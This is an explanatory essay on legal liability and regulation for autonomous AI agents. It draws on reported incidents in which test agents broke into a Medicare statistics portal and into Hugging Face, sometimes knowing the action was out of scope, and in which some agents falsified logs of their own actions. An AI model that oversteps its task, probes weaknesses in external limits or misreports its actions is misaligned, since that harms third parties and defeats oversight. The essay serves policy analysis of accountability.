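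The other break-in happened on 19 June, after OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. OpenAI's security staff had documented the breach by 12 August and emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in.

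On 16 November, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July attack, along with "Does 1-100", a customary placeholder for defendants the state may identify later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* treats the break-in as OpenAI's own attack. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Attorney General Rob Bonta told reporters that he rejected "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines", according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026).

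California's legal theory does not depend on what any agent intended. The state bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and its courts can order a company to end a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking a court order to stop the alleged practices, along with any profits from them and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. None of this would compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has found. The court has not ruled yet.

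The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* took the opposite view to Bonta's: no one can yet say who is liable when an agent breaks into a company unprompted. The law is untested, but a court that has to decide whether OpenAI was careless is in a much better position than one with no defendant. One company had built the agents, set their tasks and run them, so there was little doubt about whom to sue. These two incidents are therefore easy cases, and they provide little evidence about damage by agents whose users hide.

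### When the victim cannot find the user

In early 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published a hit piece online. Its operator later came forward, but only anonymously. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to open-source scientific software, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online (Jonas 2026, *The Accountability Gap*).

A human ran this agent and may well have been careless in letting it publish unchecked. The victim's difficulty was finding out who that human was, as after a hit-and-run.

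*IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues, proposes attaching an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, so that people who deal with the system can look up information about it. A customer could check whether the system has a safety certificate, an investigator could find out whom to question after an accident, and anyone could find out whom to contact to have a faulty system shut down. Estonia's agent code would link software to a person but, as described so far, would not identify the program or its provider.

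People who want to hide will leave out their agents' identifiers, so a law that merely requires identifiers would mainly identify the agents of honest users. Identifiers become more effective if the systems that receive agents' requests limit what unidentified agents can do. A newspaper's website could let any agent read articles but require an identifier before an agent posts a comment. A guesthouse could accept ten requests an hour from an unidentified agent and more from an identified one.

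Victims may also be able to identify an agent's user through other companies. An agent usually needs a model, a server and a way to pay, so a model provider, hosting company or bank may have the user's name. A court could order the company to disclose it to a victim with a plausible claim. This fails when somebody runs an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can copy, at home, although an internet provider may still be able to trace the connection. For victims who still cannot find the user, a legislature could set up a fund like those that compensate people hit by unidentified cars.

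Registering agents as legal persons would do no better here, because a user who leaves out an identifier would not register the agent either.

### When an agent goes beyond its instructions

The Medicare agent had an ordinary research task that did not include breaking into a government server. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the Australian lawyer Blaine Hattie explained that unauthorised access to restricted data is an offence, but a prosecutor has to prove intention or knowledge. An agent has no legal personality, so in law it can have neither. The prosecutor must instead prove that a person or company had the intention or knowledge, which Hattie thought would be very difficult if the operator neither directed nor foresaw what the agent did.

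A civil claim is easier because the victim can rely on carelessness. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the magazine that keeping a test agent out of other people's websites can be as simple as disconnecting its computer from the internet. If a precaution is that simple and the danger is well known, a court could readily find that omitting it was careless. The possible gap in the Medicare case is therefore more in punishment than in compensation.

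Australia may close this gap with a new offence. On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from its review of the Medicare breach, one of which concerns options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Britain's Bribery Act 2010 created an offence of this type. A company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, even if no director knew, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. For software agents, a parliament would have to define the forbidden result without mentioning the agent's intention, for instance as access to a computer without its owner's permission. The trial would then be about the company's precautions.

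To prevent such incidents, a user needs to limit what an agent *can* do as well as what it is told to do. METR found that agents in the July tests joined the attack even though they had recognised in their reasoning that it fell outside their assigned tasks. An agent researching medical spending needs to read published statistics, so its operator could have put it on a network that reaches only approved websites. A bank can similarly refuse payments above a set amount. An agent cannot remove a limit that another system enforces just by deciding to ignore it, but it may look for a weakness in that system, as the July agents did.

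Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gives a more general reason for such limits in *Governing AI Agents*, published in 2025. He starts with the principal-agent problem in economics. People who delegate work usually know less about it than the person doing it, and rely on pay, supervision and the threat of sanctions to keep that person honest. Kolt doubts that these methods will work well on software that makes decisions people cannot interpret, at a speed and scale they cannot follow. He would instead design agents to respect society's interests as well as their users', make the agents' activities visible to outsiders, and hold their developers and users liable.

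Liability can depend on the limits set on an agent's authority. If a traveller gave her agent a €500 limit and the agent exceeded it because of a software flaw, the provider is the obvious party to pay. If she gave it unlimited access to her bank account to save time, she bears more of the responsibility. A record of the permissions would let a court distinguish these cases, which it could not do from the agent's behaviour alone.

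### When many agents cause the damage together

About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI ran them all, so a victim did not have to work out which agent did what. METR found that one agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with that agent. Assigning liability would have been harder if each agent had belonged to a different user. A court would then have had to decide whether the user of the agent that gave out the assignments was liable for what strangers' agents did at its request.

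Agents can also cause damage without coordinating. Suppose an airline cancels the last flight out of Tallinn and 300 stranded passengers ask their agents for a room. Each agent sends the same guesthouse 40 requests within ten minutes, and the booking system fails under the 12,000 requests. One agent's 40 requests would have done no harm, and none of the passengers was careless.

Broadly, under German law, if several people took part in something dangerous and nobody can tell whose act caused the damage, each is liable for all of it. This rule fits the guesthouse case badly, because every agent contributed a little and none did anything dangerous by itself.

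A duty on providers would work better than one on users. A passenger doesn't know what the other 299 agents are doing, but a provider with 200 of them can see the surge and slow it down. Websites can already send a program a standard signal to wait before it tries again. If the law required providers to make their agents obey this signal, a provider that ignored it would be careless, and the guesthouse could claim against that provider. If every agent had obeyed every rule, the guesthouse would still bear the loss, just as it would if its system had failed because 300 people clicked at once.

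Investigators need extensive logs to reconstruct events like the July attack. METR had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, all from one company, and still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. If a dozen providers had been involved, nobody would have held the full record. A common log format and a power for courts or regulators to collect logs would therefore matter more as agents from different companies deal with one another.

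Agents must also be unable to alter their logs. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of what they did, though always on a small scale. A provider could store the log on a separate system that the agent cannot change, and the website or bank the agent deals with could keep its own. A victim could then compare the two.

Companies must also examine the logs and report what they find. OpenAI learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it, according to California's complaint. By the state's count, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of losing control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. METR wants AI companies to log all such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or review the findings, The Decoder reported. One of the Australian recommendations is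 to consider mandatory reporting with a deadline. The Australian government also plans an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

### When nobody runs the agent any more

A man in Narva pays a year in advance for a server that runs an agent to buy and resell concert tickets for him. He dies in March, but the agent keeps trading, and in June a fault makes it flood a theatre's ticket office with orders.

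The man's heirs generally take over his contracts and debts, so the theatre may have a claim against the estate for tickets the agent ordered. If he has no other heir, German law makes the state his heir. A claim for the damage is harder, because heirs who have never heard of the agent have not been careless. A similar problem can arise when a company closes down, because there may be nobody to contact after it is removed from the register.

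This is the case in which the law most clearly lacks a responsible person, though neither 2026 incident is an example of it. The remedies are mostly practical:

- An agent's keys and permissions could expire unless a human renews them, say every three months. The ticket agent would have stopped by June without anybody having to find it.
- Each agent that can spend money or change things on other people's systems could have a named person responsible for shutting it down, and a deputy in case that person dies, leaves or does not answer.
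- If neither responds to a complaint, the hosting company could have to switch the agent off within a fixed time, and pay for later damage if it does not.

The last rule resembles Europe's existing rule for online content. A company that stores other people's posts is generally not liable for them, but it can lose this protection if it learns that a post is illegal and leaves it up.

A named person can act only on what they know. OpenAI had plenty of staff who could have stopped the Medicare agent, yet the company took until August to document what the agent had done in June. A duty to shut down an agent therefore requires some monitoring, at least where the agent could do serious damage before an outsider complains.

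### Which of these rules does the AI Act contain?

The AI Act does not mention software agents as a category. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, part of its official guidance, treats the existing definitions as sufficient. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has some form of interface, which makes it an AI system, so the rules on both models and systems apply.

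The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, which would have started in August 2026. On 7 May 2026, negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal to simplify the Act, partly because key standards and guidance were unfinished, according to Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026).

| Rules | Start date | What they mean for software agents |
|---|---|---|
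| Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people | 2 February 2025 | Providers may need safeguards, for example against an agent that pressures a confused customer into buying |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | For models with "systemic risk", providers must manage risks that include autonomous use |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI |
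| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Logs, human oversight and a way to stop the system |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | The same |

The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced. The Commission had published its final guidelines on transparency on 20 July. They are not binding, but the Commission wants them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*. AAIF, a foundation for open-source agent software, explains that the guidelines name agents as an example of the systems they cover.

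The transparency rule helps victims less than its name suggests. If an agent phones a guesthouse to ask about a room, the owner must be able to tell that the caller is a machine, but the agent need not reveal whose machine it is. The rule also protects only people, so it does not require an agent that sends 12,000 requests to a booking system to disclose anything.

The duties on high-risk systems come much closer to what the four cases need. The Act requires these systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system, and those people must be able to interrupt it. A deployer with reason to think the system poses a serious risk must suspend use and tell the provider. An employer whose agent sorts job applications will have to do all this from December 2027. A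 travel-booking agent is not on the high-risk list, so its provider will not have to keep a log or name anyone to oversee it. Someone who uses an agent for purely personal purposes is not a deployer under the Act and so has none of a deployer's duties.

Another gap is that the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. It does cover tests in real-world conditions, but only planned ones, and OpenAI had planned to keep its agents inside a closed environment. A company whose released models carry systemic risk must continue to manage that risk, but it is unclear how far this duty extends to a separate prototype that the company never releases. An attack like the one in July might therefore fall largely outside the Act even if it happened in Europe.

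The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and has asked for bids to help it evaluate their safety and security. The Act does not require an identifier, a log or a shutdown contact for most ordinary agents that spend money or act on other people's systems, so Henna Virkkunen's assurance in October that the Act is enough is hard to accept for these agents. Parliament and the Council could extend those three duties to them without classifying them all as high-risk.

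### The cost to privacy and small users

If an agent used the same identifier everywhere, companies could track its user across the internet. If a woman's agent books a clinic appointment, applies for a loan and reserves a hotel under one code, anyone who obtains the three records can connect them. A register could reduce this danger by giving her agent a different code for each service and connecting the codes only on a court's order. But the register would then hold the links between all her codes, which would make it a target for thieves and for governments that want to watch their citizens.

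Logs are even more intrusive. The log of an agent that answers email contains messages from other people who never agreed to be logged. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues compared identifiers, live monitoring and activity logs, including versions of each that differ in how intrusive they are and how much an investigator can learn from them. They warned about the risks to privacy and about power concentrating in the companies that would do the monitoring.

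A legislature can ease the conflict between privacy and victims' need for evidence by setting how long providers must keep each type of log data. Victims have three years to sue under the Product Liability Directive, but the AI Act only requires logs to be kept for at least six months. Storing everyone's logs for three years would help a few victims but reduce everyone's privacy. A better rule would require providers to delete most logs after some months but preserve the relevant part once somebody reports damage. Victims who discover the damage late would still lose this evidence.

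The cost also falls unevenly. A large provider can build identifiers and secure logs into its product once and spread the expense over millions of customers, but a plumber who runs a free program on his own computer would have to arrange both himself. If banks and shops accepted only agents from certified companies, he might have to switch to one of those agents, and a small developer might never get certified. To limit the burden, the law could exempt agents that only read public pages or prepare drafts for their users. Chan, Kolt and colleagues likewise thought identifiers were most justified for systems that can have a large effect on the world, such as by making payments or contacting people.

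### Where a limited legal status might still help

Legal status could help most with an agent that has money but no owner. Its founder might leave it running on many strangers' computers, with digital currency that only the program can spend, and then disappear. If the agent damaged a theatre's systems, the theatre might find no user, company or heir to sue, even though the agent had money to pay for the damage. A status limited to being sued and paying from that money would let the theatre bring a claim against the agent, much as some legal systems let creditors bring claims against a ship. A judge could then appoint somebody to manage the funds and stop the program.

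Such a judgment would be useful only if the court could enforce it against the currency. That might not be possible until the agent used an exchange or bank that obeys court orders. Parliament could also let courts appoint an administrator for money that no known person controls, which would achieve much the same without giving the agent any legal status.

When an agent goes beyond its instructions, a legal status with duties but no rights could help a victim hold the operator liable, as an employer is for an employee's acts. The Estonian taskforce's rule that a program's acts count as its user's would do the same, without requiring a court to decide which copy of the model had broken the law.

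When many agents cause damage together, a compensation fund might be a more useful legal person than the agents. Providers could form an association, pay into it according to the traffic their agents generate, and let victims sue it when they cannot trace the damage to one company. The law already allows associations to own money and appear in court.
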